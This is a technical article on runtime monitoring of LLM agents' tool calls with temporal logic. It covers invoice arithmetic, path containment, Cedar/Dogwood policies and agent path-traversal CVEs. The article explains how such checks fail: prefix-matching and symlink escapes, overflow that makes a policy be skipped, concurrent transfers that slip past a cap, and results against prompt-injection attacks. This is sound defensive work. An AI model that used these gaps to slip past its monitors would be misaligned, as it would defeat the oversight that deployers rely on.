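# Temporal rules that relate tool-call arguments by arithmetic and string operations

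## Tool-call traces, temporal rules and relations that must be computed

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools such as a payment service, a file system or a mailbox. The model writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Whoever deploys such an agent will want some requests refused, but often the request alone isn't enough to identify them. For example, whether a payment of 20,400 cents is correct or fraudulent may depend on the total of an invoice that the agent opened earlier and on the discount that a manager granted. A rule for this case has to check both the order of events and the arithmetic. Since 2025, several research groups have supervised agents with temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about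 order in time. It handles the ordering well, but the arithmetic causes most of the difficulty.

### Tool calls and traces

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents, records each tool call as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. The trace is the ordered record of all the calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also stores a reading of the tool's internal state just before each call, because the call history sometimes lacks a fact that a rule needs, such as the card originally used to pay for an order. The rules below don't need that reading. They apply to the following trace, with amounts in cents so that every number is an integer.

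| Position | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice(id = "INV-7")` | total = 24000 |
| 1 | `request_discount(id = "INV-7")` | approved = 3600 |
| 2 | `pay(id = "INV-7", amount = 20400)` | "paid" |
| 3 | `confirm_directory(path = "/srv/reports")` | "yes" |
| 4 | `write(path = "/srv/reports/july.csv")` | "written" |
| 5 | `write(path = "/srv/payroll/july.csv")` | none yet |

The tool sends the question to a manager at position 1 and to the user at position 3. The agent has proposed the last call, but the tool has not run. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), the result field stays unavailable until the tool returns. The result then completes the existing record without adding a position, so positions count the agent's actions. A rule meant to stop a call can therefore use the call's arguments and everything that earlier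 calls returned, but not the call's own result.

The trace also has to contain the approval and the confirmation as events, and often it does not. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, searched public collections of recorded agent runs for explicit approvals. They found none in 6,899 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads. Each of those runs has a single user message, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, but as free text in the conversation, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool. A deployer who wants rules like the ones below has to route approvals through a tool, as positions 1 and 3 do, or extract them from the conversation by a less dependable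 method.

### Temporal operators and variables

Linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf for short, starts from plain propositions, each true or false at each position, and combines them with operators that refer to other positions. Four operators are enough here:

- **G** φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later position.
- **F** φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later position.
- **O** φ, "once": φ holds now or held at some earlier position.
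- φ **S** ψ, "since": ψ holds now or held at some earlier position, and φ has held at every position after that one, up to and including the present.

If p is a distance check and q is a flight booking, G(q → O p) requires a check before any booking. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that holds agents to company manuals, uses exactly this form. The operator O ("once") includes the present position, but a check and a booking are different tool calls and cannot share a position, so the check must come earlier. LTLf can express the same prerequisite with future operators alone, by forbidding bookings until a check occurs. The operator S ("since") suits permissions that can lapse. If users could withdraw their confirmation of a directory, ¬revoked S confirmed would hold only while the confirmation stands.

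Propositions alone are too coarse for arguments. One of the manual's rules in MENTOR forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. If the proposition "distance is small" does not record which route it concerns, a single short route grounds every later flight, including the long ones. A first-order temporal logic repairs this with variables, which take a value at one event and keep it for use at another. Kekatos and colleagues work in such a logic, metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which can also set time limits. One of their rules for banking agents amounts to this:

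```
G ∀p ( transfer(p) → O known_payee(p) )
```

For every payee p, the rule allows a transfer to p only if p appeared earlier in the account data. In a replay of AgentDojo's recorded banking runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o, this rule caught 70.0% of the successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. A cruder rule against unapproved transfers, which flagged every transfer because the data contained no approvals, caught 79.2% of the attacks and flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. Both false-alarm rates are based on only 25 harmless runs. Across all the models in the collection, adding the payee variable removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and added none.

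### The two rules

The invoice rule, in words: whenever the agent pays amount a on invoice i, it has earlier read i with some total t, somebody has approved a discount d for i, and a equals t minus d. As a formula:

```
G ∀i ∀a ( pay(i, a) → ∃t ∃d ( O read(i, t) ∧ O approved(i, d) ∧ a = t − d ) )
```

Here `read(i, t)` holds at a position where `read_invoice` ran on invoice i and returned total t, and `approved(i, d)` holds where `request_discount` returned d for i. At position 2 of the trace, i is INV-7 and a is 20,400. Looking back, the formula finds t = 24,000 and d = 3,600, and the subtraction comes out right. (An invoice at full price needs an approved discount of zero under this wording.)

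Under the directory rule, the agent may write to a path p only if the user has earlier confirmed some directory d that contains p.

```
G ∀p ( write(p) → ∃d ( O confirmed(d) ∧ inside(p, d) ) )
```

Position 4 satisfies the rule, but position 5 does not because the payroll file is outside `/srv/reports`, the only confirmed directory. The relation `inside` is path containment, which needs a careful definition because several paths can refer to the same file.

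Both rules need more than a fixed limit. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a contract that caps refunds at 42 dollars, so a proposed refund of 50 dollars fails before the tool runs. Whoever writes the invoice rule can't specify 20,400 in advance, because the right amount changes with each invoice and discount.

### What equality can and cannot express

Many useful rules only need to check whether values are equal. For example, Kamath and colleagues require an agent to open a file before reading it, and the condition `f1 == f2` checks that both calls refer to the same file. The payee rule above also needs only an equality check.

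The invoice rule cannot be expressed using only equality, quantifiers and temporal operators. The correct payment, 20,400 cents, does not appear in the trace before position 2, so an equality test can establish only that it differs from 24,000 and from 3,600. The same is true of 20,399 cents. Swapping 20,400 and 20,399 wherever they occur in a trace keeps equal values equal and different values different, so a formula built only from these elements gives the same result before and after the swap. It must therefore accept the payment that is a cent short or reject the correct one. Writing particular numbers into the formula helps only with those numbers. Because a formula has finite length and invoice totals have no upper limit, some invoice will always fall outside the list.

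The directory rule fails in the same way. If we cut the trace after position 4 and replace the path there with `/srv/payroll/july.csv`, an equality test can establish only that both the old and new paths differ from `/srv/reports`.

There is a way round this, which is to have somebody else do the computing. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) has to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised. The check has already worked out the figure and returned it, so the rule needs only to match two numbers:

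```
G ∀o ∀a ( refund(o, a) → O authorised(o, a) )
```

An accounts department could do the same with a tool `amount_due` that returns 20,400 for INV-7. The tool then does the arithmetic, and the rule is only as reliable as the tool's subtraction. Elkoussy and Perez also use equality, but they compute the values beforehand. In their benchmark, a Python function carries out each task in advance and records the correct trace, so even an argument computed from earlier outputs becomes a literal value to compare against. This works for a benchmark, but a live agent has no precomputed trace. Supplying the values is also harder for paths than for amounts, because a tool cannot list in advance every file that an agent might create in a directory. When the derived value has not been supplied, the rule language itself must include subtraction and path containment.

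### Symbols with a fixed meaning

Logicians call a symbol interpreted if its meaning is fixed and uninterpreted otherwise. The minus sign is interpreted because it means the same thing on every trace, while `read` is uninterpreted because whether `read(INV-7, 24000)` holds depends on what happened. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) uses both kinds in an example about an agent that shops for concert tickets. In the condition price(t) < price(b), "less than" is interpreted and `price` is uninterpreted. The function `price` behaves like a column in a database table, and the only assumption about it is that the same ticket always has the same price.

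A theory is a set of interpreted symbols together with the facts that hold of them. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) replaces the propositions of LTLf with formulas over such a theory. Its usual example is linear integer arithmetic, which has the integers, addition and comparison, but no multiplication of one variable by another. In this theory, the formula G(x = y + y) requires x to be twice y at every position. The invoice rule, a = t − d, fits in the same theory because it can be written as a + d = t. The directory rule needs a theory of strings, with operations such as joining two strings and testing whether one begins with the other.

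An atom is the smallest true-or-false statement in a rule, such as `read(i, t)`, `a = t − d` or `inside(p, d)`. Quantifiers, connectives and temporal operators only combine atoms. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula made of atoms over given theories and searches for values that make it true. It returns "satisfiable", usually with the values it found, "unsatisfiable", or "unknown" if it stops without deciding. For a + 3,600 = 24,000, it finds a = 20,400. With the added condition a > 21,000, it returns "unsatisfiable". Anand and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues all use the Z3 solver, but for quite different purposes.

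### Known and unknown arguments

Those jobs differ because they involve two easily confused questions about a rule. One is whether the recorded calls, with all their arguments given, break the rule. The other is whether future calls could still satisfy it.

When the agent proposes `pay("INV-7", 20400)`, every value in the atom a = t − d is known, so a program can subtract 3,600 from 24,000 and compare the result with 20,400. This pointwise evaluation needs no solver. Xiao and colleagues evaluate every atom this way, which leaves only true and false values in the temporal part of the rule and makes it ordinary LTLf again. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, and let the conditions on arguments be arbitrary Python functions. Their policy for the request "Pay my Acme invoice" stores the invoice list that the agent read and checks the proposed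 amount against it, which blocks a made-up figure. They note that formalisms meant for analysis in advance restrict such conditions to equality so that questions about all possible traces remain decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer them in finite time. Sapien doesn't need this restriction because it evaluates conditions only on actual values.

When an argument is unknown, a program has to search for a value that satisfies the rule. Suppose the agent proposes to pay the full 24,000 cents. Evaluation rejects the call, but to find the correct amount, a program has to treat a as a variable and solve for it. MENTOR does this with flight bookings. It evaluates the proposed arguments directly, and if they break a constraint, it replaces them with variables, uses Z3 to solve for new values, and suggests the repaired call to the agent.

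Calls that lie wholly in the future are harder to handle. The two running rules do not show this by themselves because they refer only to earlier calls. A wrong payment breaks the invoice rule for good, and a trace that has not broken it can stop at any point. The difficulty appears once a rule also requires something to happen. Suppose that every invoice the agent reads must eventually be paid, that no payment may exceed 20,000 cents, and that no discount may exceed 3,600. Right after position 0, when the trace records only that INV-7 has a total of 24,000, it is already impossible to satisfy all the rules. A payment a and a discount d within those limits add up to at most 23,600, so no later call can satisfy a + d = 24,000 (assuming that the invoice total does not change). A monitor that evaluates only recorded calls would not detect a definite violation until the session ended with the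 invoice unpaid.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish a rule that the trace currently violates but later calls could still satisfy from one that no continuation can satisfy. Detecting the second case as soon as it arises is called anticipatory monitoring. In the ticket example of Gianola and colleagues, the agent must always keep the cheapest offer, and its principal also requires it to end up with a particular ticket priced at 100 euros. Once the agent holds a cheaper offer, it can no longer meet that requirement.

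For each call the agent proposes, even one whose arguments are all written out, Kamath and colleagues use Z3 in this way to check whether any continuation of the trace complies with the rules. For the unpaid invoice, a single query about one payment and one discount is enough. Where a rule passes numbers from step to step, the solver may have to consider continuations of any length. Gianola and colleagues point out that even simple arithmetic then makes the general problem undecidable.

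## Stating a rule about amounts

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy is a service that permits or refuses each tool call an agent makes. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Deployers write its rules in Cedar, a policy language whose rules apply to one request at a time, or in Dogwood, which adds conditions on earlier calls in the same session. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

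τ-bench's retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues' version of the rule leaves out "existing". They check the first option against the tool's records, but for the second they test only whether the payment method's identifier contains the text `gift_card`. Another customer's gift card passes that test, so only the refund tool itself could still stop the refund.

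The invoice rule leaves more room for such slips because it computes a value. The sentence "the payment equals the invoice total minus the discount" does not specify what kind of number an amount is, how to convert a percentage to whole cents, which total to use if the agent has seen several, or what happens if a value is missing.

### Step 1: choose the number type

Many programs store fractional amounts in binary floating point, usually as a 64-bit number called a double. A double is a whole number multiplied by a power of two. Most amounts in dollars and cents don't have that form, so the program stores the nearest double. If an invoice is for 199.99 dollars and the discount is 100.00, the subtraction gives 99.99000000000001, and an exact equality test rejects the agent's correct proposal to pay 99.99. This happens because doubles between 128 and 256 are twice as far apart as those between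 64 and 128. The result of the subtraction keeps the coarser rounding error of 199.99, while the program rounds the proposed 99.99 more finely. With a discount of 30.00, the total and the payment are both above 128, and the test 199.99 − 30.00 = 169.99 succeeds. A deployer who tries the rule only on small discounts could therefore miss the fault.

For payments, the simplest way to avoid the problem is to use integers that count the currency's smallest unit: 19,999 − 10,000 is exactly 9,999 cents. A fixed-point decimal is an integer with an agreed place for the decimal point, so addition and subtraction are also exact as long as the result fits in the available digits. A rational number, stored as a numerator and a denominator, can represent even a third of a dollar exactly, but a payment of that amount must still be rounded to a whole cent.

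The values must also reach the checker unchanged. Tool arguments usually travel as JSON, a text format that sets no limit on the digits of a number, but many programs read every JSON number into a double. Doubles can't represent every whole number above 2^53, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. For this reason, the rule language described in Progress' *Basic data types*, which runs on JavaScript, caps integers at 9007199254740991. That is enough for invoices in cents, since the cap is about 90 trillion dollars. It is too low for the cryptocurrency ether, which has 18 decimal places, because an amount in its smallest unit passes the cap before it reaches one hundredth of an ether.

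Fractions cause errors much sooner. If a program reads 19.99 as a double, multiplies it by 100 and drops the fraction, it gets 1,998 cents instead of 1,999, because the product comes out as 1998.9999999999998. It is safer for the tool to accept integer cents, or a string such as "19.99" that the checker parses as a decimal.

Cedar has no floating-point type. Its documentation describes a 64-bit integer called Long and a decimal with at most four digits after the point. In AgentCore Policy, the tool's declaration, not the rule's author, determines which type an argument has. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an `integer` argument becomes a Long and a `number` argument becomes a decimal. A decimal can hold 15% of 199.99 exactly (29.9985), but not 12.5% of it (24.99875), which needs five digits after the point.

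More seriously, Cedar's decimals support comparison but not arithmetic. In the multiplication examples that Context7 reproduces from Cedar's manual, both operands must be Longs, as they must for addition and subtraction. If a payment tool declares its amount as a `number`, the author can compare a payment with a fixed limit but cannot write t − d.

An integer still needs a unit. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a refund tool takes `amount` as a Long, and the sentence "$2,500 or less" becomes `amount <= 2500`. AWS warns that the document and the tool must use the same unit. This policy caps refunds at $25 if `amount` is in cents, while an amount in whole dollars means no refund can include cents.

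### Step 2: fix the rounding

So far the discount has been an amount that a manager approved. If the manager approves 15% instead, somebody has to convert the percentage to an amount in cents. On an invoice of 199.99, 15% is 29.9985. Half-up rounding moves an exact half cent up, while half-even rounding moves it to the nearest even cent. Both methods give 30.00 here because 29.9985 is not halfway between two cents, so the payment is 169.99. On an invoice of 199.90, the discount is 29.985, so half-up rounding gives 29.99 and half-even rounding gives 29.98.

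It also matters what the program rounds. The vendor's software may compute the discount line by line, as in this invoice, whose lines add up to 199.99:

| Line | 15% exactly | Half-up | Half-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.90 | 7.485 | 7.49 | 7.48 |
| 50.30 | 7.545 | 7.55 | 7.54 |
| 99.79 | 14.9685 | 14.97 | 14.97 |
| Sum | 29.9985 | 30.01 | 29.99 |

The payment is now 169.98 with half-up rounding per line, 170.00 with half-even rounding per line, and 169.99 with either method on the whole invoice. Rounding the payment instead of the discount can also change the result. On the invoice of 199.90, rounding the discount half-up leaves 169.91 to pay, but rounding the payment half-up takes 85% of the total, 169.915, to 169.92.

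Once the author has settled on a method, the rule can state it without any division. For t and d in cents, with t at least zero, the following holds exactly when d is 15% of t, rounded half-up:

```
15·t − 50 < 100·d ≤ 15·t + 50
```

For t = 19,999, the rule allows only d = 3,000. For half-even rounding, 100·d and 15·t may differ by at most 50, and d must be even when they differ by exactly 50. Both versions are linear if the rule's author writes 15 as a constant. If the rate comes from an earlier tool call, the rule multiplies two variables and becomes nonlinear.

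Sometimes the author can't find out how the vendor rounds. An equality test will then refuse some correct payments, and a small tolerance is safer:

```
−2 ≤ a − (t − d) ≤ 2
```

A tolerance of two cents is right for an invoice with three lines. Rounding shifts each line by at most half a cent, and rounding the whole invoice shifts the reference amount by at most another half. For n lines the largest possible difference is (n + 1)/2 cents, so an invoice with 99 lines would need a tolerance of 50 cents. With a two-cent tolerance, the rule accepts five amounts around 169.99, from 169.97 to 170.01, instead of one. An agent that always pays the highest of them loses 200 dollars over 10,000 payments. A percentage tolerance is more dangerous because it grows with the invoice. On an invoice for 24,000 dollars, 1% is 240 dollars. To prevent overpayment, the rule's author can make the tolerance one-sided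 and accept only amounts at or below t − d. AgentSpec, the rule language in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), can also require the user to confirm a transaction before it runs, which would suit a payment that is a few cents off.

If amounts must arrive as doubles, allowing a difference of less than half a cent barely weakens the rule. Two different amounts in whole cents are at least 0.01 apart, so |a − (t − d)| < 0.005 accepts 99.99 in the floating-point example above and rejects 99.98 and 100.00. It also accepts 99.994, so the rule or the payment tool should check that the amount is a whole number of cents.

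### Step 3: fix which earlier value counts

Vendors correct invoices. In this trace, again in cents, the agent reads INV-7 a second time and finds a lower total.

| Position | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice(id = "INV-7")` | total = 24000 |
| 1 | `request_discount(id = "INV-7")` | approved = 3600 |
| 2 | `read_invoice(id = "INV-7")` | total = 21000 |
| 3 | `pay(id = "INV-7", amount = 20400)` | none yet |

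The invoice rule uses O ("once") for the total, so any total the agent has ever read satisfies it. At position 3, the rule accepts a payment of 20,400, which is the total from position 0 (t = 24,000) minus 3,600, although the vendor is now owed less. It would also accept 17,400. Every further reading or approval adds to the amounts the rule accepts. If the manager had also approved a second discount of 3,150, the rule would accept four amounts, including 20,850, which combines the old total with the new discount.

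The operator S ("since") can pick out the latest total:

```
latest(i, t)  :=  (¬∃t′ read(i, t′)) S read(i, t)
```

`latest(i, t)` holds if the agent read i with total t and has not read i again since. At position 3, it fails for t = 24,000 because the agent later read i again, and it holds for t = 21,000. With `latest(i, t)` in place of `O read(i, t)`, the rule rejects 20,400 and accepts 17,400.

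Whether 17,400 is right depends on what the manager approved. The discount of 3,600 was 15% of the old total, and 15% of the new one is 3,150. If an approval is valid only for the total it was based on, the rule has to look at both together:

```
(¬∃d′ approved(i, d′)) S ( approved(i, d) ∧ latest(i, t) )
```

This condition picks the most recent approval and requires t to have been the latest total at that moment. At position 1 the latest total was 24,000, so no value of d works for t = 21,000. The agent has to request a new discount before it can pay anything.

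"Latest" here means the latest total the agent has read. If the vendor corrects the invoice and the agent doesn't look again, the latest total in the trace is still the old one. The rule can limit how old the reading may be. Dogwood requires such a limit in every temporal condition, and AWS's *Temporal policies* sets the maximum at 24 hours. Another remedy is to query the tool's current state just before the payment, as Kamath and colleagues do.

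None of these versions prevents the agent from paying the correct amount twice. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives an example in which a refund can't exceed the purchase price and each order can be refunded only once. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses `since` to block repeat transfers. Its example requires an approval within the last hour and no completed transfer since that approval. The example checks for completed transfers because the call under review would otherwise count as a transfer and block itself. But if the agent sends two transfers at the same moment, neither has completed when the check runs, so this condition allows both.

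InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem with a running total, which an invoice rule would need if the vendor accepted instalments. Three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive before any of them has finished. A 5,000-dollar cap on the sum of completed transfers allows all three, whereas a cap on the sum of requested transfers refuses the third. Whoever writes the rule then has to know whether a refused request stays in the sum. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about this. *Authoring temporal policies* describes a request event as one "recorded for each authorized request", while the post on natural-language authoring counts refused attempts as well. After the refusal, a transfer of 500 dollars would bring the total to 4,500 and be allowed if refused requests are left out, but would bring it to 6,500 and be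 refused if they are counted.

Dogwood's history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history, so a rule against paying an invoice twice needs support from the payment system.

### Step 4: decide what happens when a value is missing or makes no sense

If an author doesn't choose an outcome for these cases, the logic or the language determines it. For payments, the requirement should be false in all of them and the call should not run, because an agent can correct a refused request, but a wrong payment may be hard to recover.

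| Case | Without a guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The payment has no amount | The rule holds and the call passes | Require an integer amount in every payment |
| The amount is the string "20400" | False or an error, depending on the operator | The same |
| The trace has no total or no discount | False, because no t or d exists | None needed |
| The rule divides by a total of zero | An error or an arbitrary value | Multiply instead, and require t > 0 |
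| The total is in dollars and the payment in euros | 20,400 equals 20,400 and the call passes | Use one currency variable throughout |
| The discount is −3,600 | A payment of 27,600 passes | Require 0 ≤ d < t |

The first case, a call with no amount, is easy to overlook. The invoice rule begins "for every i and a, if the agent pays a on i", so a call with no amount satisfies it because there is no value of a to check. A second rule can fix this by requiring every call to `pay` to have an invoice number, an integer amount and a currency. In Cedar, policies can test for a missing argument with the operator `has`. A policy that permits payments should require the argument to be present, while one that forbids large payments should also forbid those with no amount.

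Cedar's operators handle values of the wrong type differently, so `5 == "5"` evaluates to false but `3 < "3"` produces an error. Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Suppose a refund tool takes whole dollars and a deployer forbids refunds above 500 dollars with the condition `context.input.amount * 100 > 50000`. A proposed refund of 10^17 dollars makes the product larger than the largest Long, about 9.2 × 10^18. The multiplication fails, Cedar skips the policy, and the refund goes ahead if any other policy permits it. A limit on amounts is therefore safer in a permitting policy, because the same error then stops that policy from permitting the call, and Cedar refuses every call that no policy permits.

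Rules about rates, such as "no discount above 15%", tend to involve division. If d is the discount and t is the invoice total, the rule can be written as d/t ≤ 0.15, which is undefined when the total is zero. Programs usually raise an error or return a special value in that case. SMT solvers that follow SMT-LIB, the common standard for their input, allow d/0 to be any number, so a solver may find the condition satisfiable by choosing a convenient value. The form 100·d ≤ 15·t avoids the division and correctly rules out any discount above zero when t = 0. The two forms agree only for positive totals, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. This matters for credit notes, which have negative totals.

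For currencies, it's enough to give each of the three events a currency argument and use the same variable c in all of them. Then no total matches a payment in euros on a dollar invoice. If the agent has to convert currencies, the exchange rate must appear in the trace as a separate tool result, and the converted amount needs its own rounding rule.

With these choices, and with `latest` extended by the currency, the rule about the amount becomes:

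```
G ∀i ∀a ∀c ( pay(i, a, c) → ∃t ∃d (
    latest(i, t, c)
    ∧ (¬∃d′ ∃c′ approved(i, d′, c′)) S ( approved(i, d, c) ∧ latest(i, t, c) )
    ∧ 0 ≤ d ∧ d < t
    ∧ a = t − d ) )
```

The condition contains three S operators, two of them inside `latest`, which is the most that AgentCore Policy accepts in one policy. However, the examples in *Authoring temporal policies* tie a call to an earlier result by requiring two fields to be equal, and none of them subtracts one earlier value from another. A deployer who follows that pattern can use the `amount_due` tool instead and decide there how to handle rounding, corrections and currencies.

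## Stating that a path lies inside a confirmed directory

The directory rule relies on the relation `inside(p, d)`, which should hold when the directory d contains the path p. A sound definition of `inside` treats a path as a list of names. Testing only whether the string p begins with the string d correctly accepts `/srv/reports/july.csv` as inside `/srv/reports`, but it also accepts `/srv/reports-old/july.csv`, which is in a directory the user never confirmed. At least two widely used agent tools have shipped with this mistake.

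### From strings to lists of names

On a Unix system, where slashes separate the names, the definition takes four steps:

1. Make both paths absolute. If a path doesn't begin with a slash, put the tool's working directory in front of it.
2. Resolve "." and "..". Drop every "." and every empty name, and let each ".." remove the name before it.
3. Split both paths at the slashes, so that `/srv/reports` becomes the list (srv, reports).
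4. Test whether the directory's list is an initial segment of the path's list.

If the path's names are p₁ to pₘ and the directory's names are d₁ to dₙ, the last step is:

```
inside(p, d)  :=  n ≤ m  ∧  p₁ = d₁  ∧  …  ∧  pₙ = dₙ
```

In the example trace, the write at position 4 has the names (srv, reports, july.csv), which begin with (srv, reports). The write at position 5 has (srv, payroll, july.csv) and fails because its second name is payroll instead of reports.

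Step 1 uses the tool's working directory because the tool opens the file. A request to write `july.csv` means `/srv/reports/july.csv` only if the tool is running in `/srv/reports`. The monitor must also expand abbreviations exactly as the tool does. According to *os.path*, the manual for Python's path functions, Python doesn't replace a leading `~` with the user's home directory, as a Unix shell does, unless the program calls a function to do so. If the working directory is `/srv/reports` and the agent asks to write `~/july.csv`, a monitor that doesn't expand the `~` gets `/srv/reports/~/july.csv` and accepts the call, but a tool that passes the path through a shell writes to the home directory.

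Joining the confirmed directory to the agent's path doesn't guarantee that the result lies inside that directory. If the agent's path is absolute, Python's `os.path.join` discards the directory, so joining `/srv/reports` and `/srv/payroll/july.csv` returns `/srv/payroll/july.csv`.

In step 2, only a name that is exactly two dots goes up a level. A Python library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a function for this check, described in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*. For a relative path, the function adds one to a counter for each ordinary name, subtracts one for each "..", and rejects the path if the counter falls below zero. It therefore accepts `a/../b` and rejects `a/../../b`. It also accepts a file called `1.0..2.0`, which a check for two dots anywhere in the string would reject.

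Step 2 has to come before step 4 because Python's `is_relative_to` method only compares the paths. *GH-99334* (Gale, 2024) added a note to Python's documentation that the method doesn't access the file system or treat ".." specially. It therefore treats `/srv/reports/../payroll/july.csv` as inside `/srv/reports`.

Under this definition a directory lies inside itself, because n may equal m. This is harmless when the agent lists or writes files. For a deletion tool, the rule's author may prefer n < m, so that the agent can delete reports but not the confirmed directory itself. The root directory `/` has an empty list of names, so every absolute path is inside it, and a user who confirms `/` confirms the entire file system.

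### String prefix against component prefix

The table compares the plain string test with the four steps.

| Confirmed directory d | Path p | p starts with d | inside(p, d) | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/reports` | `/srv/reports/july.csv` | yes | yes | Ordinary case |
| `/srv/reports` | `/srv/reports-old/july.csv` | yes | no | Sibling whose name begins with "reports" |
| `/srv/reports` | `/srv/reports/../payroll/july.csv` | yes | no | ".." leads out of the directory |
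| `/srv/reports/` | `/srv/reports` | no | yes | Trailing slash |
| `/srv/reports` | `/srv/./reports/july.csv` | no | yes | "." has no effect |
| `/srv/reports` | `july.csv`, with working directory `/srv/reports` | no | yes | Relative path |
| `/srv/reports` | `/srv/Reports/july.csv` | no | no | Letter case: the same directory on some systems |
| `/srv/café`, with é as one character | `/srv/café/july.csv`, with é as e plus an accent | no | no | Unicode form: the same directory on some systems |

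Whether two paths that differ only in letter case or Unicode encoding refer to the same directory depends on the file system. Windows and macOS ignore letter case by default, while Linux usually distinguishes it. Python's `normcase` function converts paths to lower case on Windows and leaves them unchanged elsewhere, so on a typical Mac the component test would refuse a file inside the directory if its path were capitalized differently. Converting to lower case everywhere would be a worse mistake, because on Linux the rule would then accept writes to `/srv/Reports`, a separate directory. Most Linux file systems also compare Unicode names byte by byte, so they can hold two directories called `café` that look identical to the user who confirms one of them.

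A monitor with access to the file system can use Python's `samefile` to check whether two paths refer to the same file or directory, rather than guess. The function compares the paths' device numbers and inode numbers. An inode number is the number a file system uses internally for a file or directory. `samefile` raises an error if either path doesn't exist, so it can't check a file that the agent is about to create. The file's parent directories usually exist, so the monitor can compare each existing ancestor of p with d.

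### The flaw in the reference Filesystem server

MCP's maintainers publish a reference server called Filesystem, which gives an agent access to files in directories the deployer allows. *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the server's path check. In versions older than 0.6.4 (2025.7.01 in the newer numbering), an agent could reach files outside the allowed directories if their paths began with the same characters as an allowed directory's path. GitHub rated the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

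There are two version numbers because the package has used two numbering schemes. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, lists every version up to 0.6.2 as affected, along with those from 2025.1.14 up to but not including 2025.7.1. Its text gives 0.6.3 as the first safe version in the older scheme, while NVD gives 0.6.4. Both records recommend 2025.7.1.

According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, a security vendor's analysis of the patch, the server used a simple `startsWith` check, and the corrected function also looks for the separator after the directory's name. With "+" for joining strings, the two conditions are:

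```
wrong:      startsWith(p, d)
corrected:  p = d  ∨  startsWith(p, d + "/")
```

If both paths have gone through steps 1 and 2, the corrected condition gives the same result as the component test except when d is the root directory. In that case, d + "/" is "//", which no normalised path begins with, so a program that uses the string version has to handle the root separately.

Python's `commonprefix` and `commonpath` differ in the same way. Given `/srv/reports` and `/srv/reports-old/july.csv`, `commonprefix` compares them character by character and returns `/srv/reports`, which wrongly suggests that the file is inside that directory. `commonpath` compares them name by name and returns `/srv`. Python 3.15 deprecated `commonprefix` in favour of `commonpath`.

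Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the same fault. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* records that versions below 0.2.111 used "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison" to keep the agent within its working directory.

A correct comparison can still give the wrong answer if an earlier step damages the path. On Windows, network share addresses begin with two backslashes, as in `\\server\share`. Christian-Sidak, in *Fix isPathWithinAllowedDirectories for UNC paths on Windows*, reported that the corrected Filesystem server could lose one of them while normalising the path. The server then treated the address as a location on the C: drive and refused every file on an allowed share. Wrongly refusing access is safer than wrongly allowing it, but this error makes the server useless for network shares.

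### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a directory entry that redirects the operating system to another path. Suppose `/srv/reports/archive` is a link to `/srv/payroll`. The four steps accept a write to `/srv/reports/archive/july.csv`, but the write changes `/srv/payroll/july.csv`. If `archive` were an ordinary directory, the same write would stay inside `/srv/reports`. The strings p and d are identical in both cases, so no test that uses only those strings can be right in both. Containment therefore depends on the state of the file system as well as on p and d.

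Links also make step 2 unreliable. It shortens `/srv/reports/archive/../july.csv` to `/srv/reports/july.csv`. A Unix system instead follows the `archive` link to `/srv/payroll`, goes up to `/srv` when it reaches "..", and opens `/srv/july.csv`. Neil (2025) notes in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article on the Go programming language blog, that Windows instead opens `b` when given `a/../b`, even if `a` does not exist.

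The definition therefore depends on the file system's state, σ. Let real_σ(p) be the absolute path the system reaches by working through p from left to right, following every link and resolving every "." and ".." as they come up.

```
inside_σ(p, d)  :=  the names in real_σ(d) are an initial segment of the names in real_σ(p)
```

The definition resolves both paths. If `/srv/reports` is a link to `/data/reports`, resolving only p gives `/data/reports/july.csv`, and the comparison with `/srv/reports` wrongly fails. The function `safe_join` in MCP's Python library resolves the base directory, joins the agent's path to it, resolves the result and then calls `is_relative_to`. It refuses absolute paths, so the agent has to ask for `july.csv`, not `/srv/reports/july.csv`.

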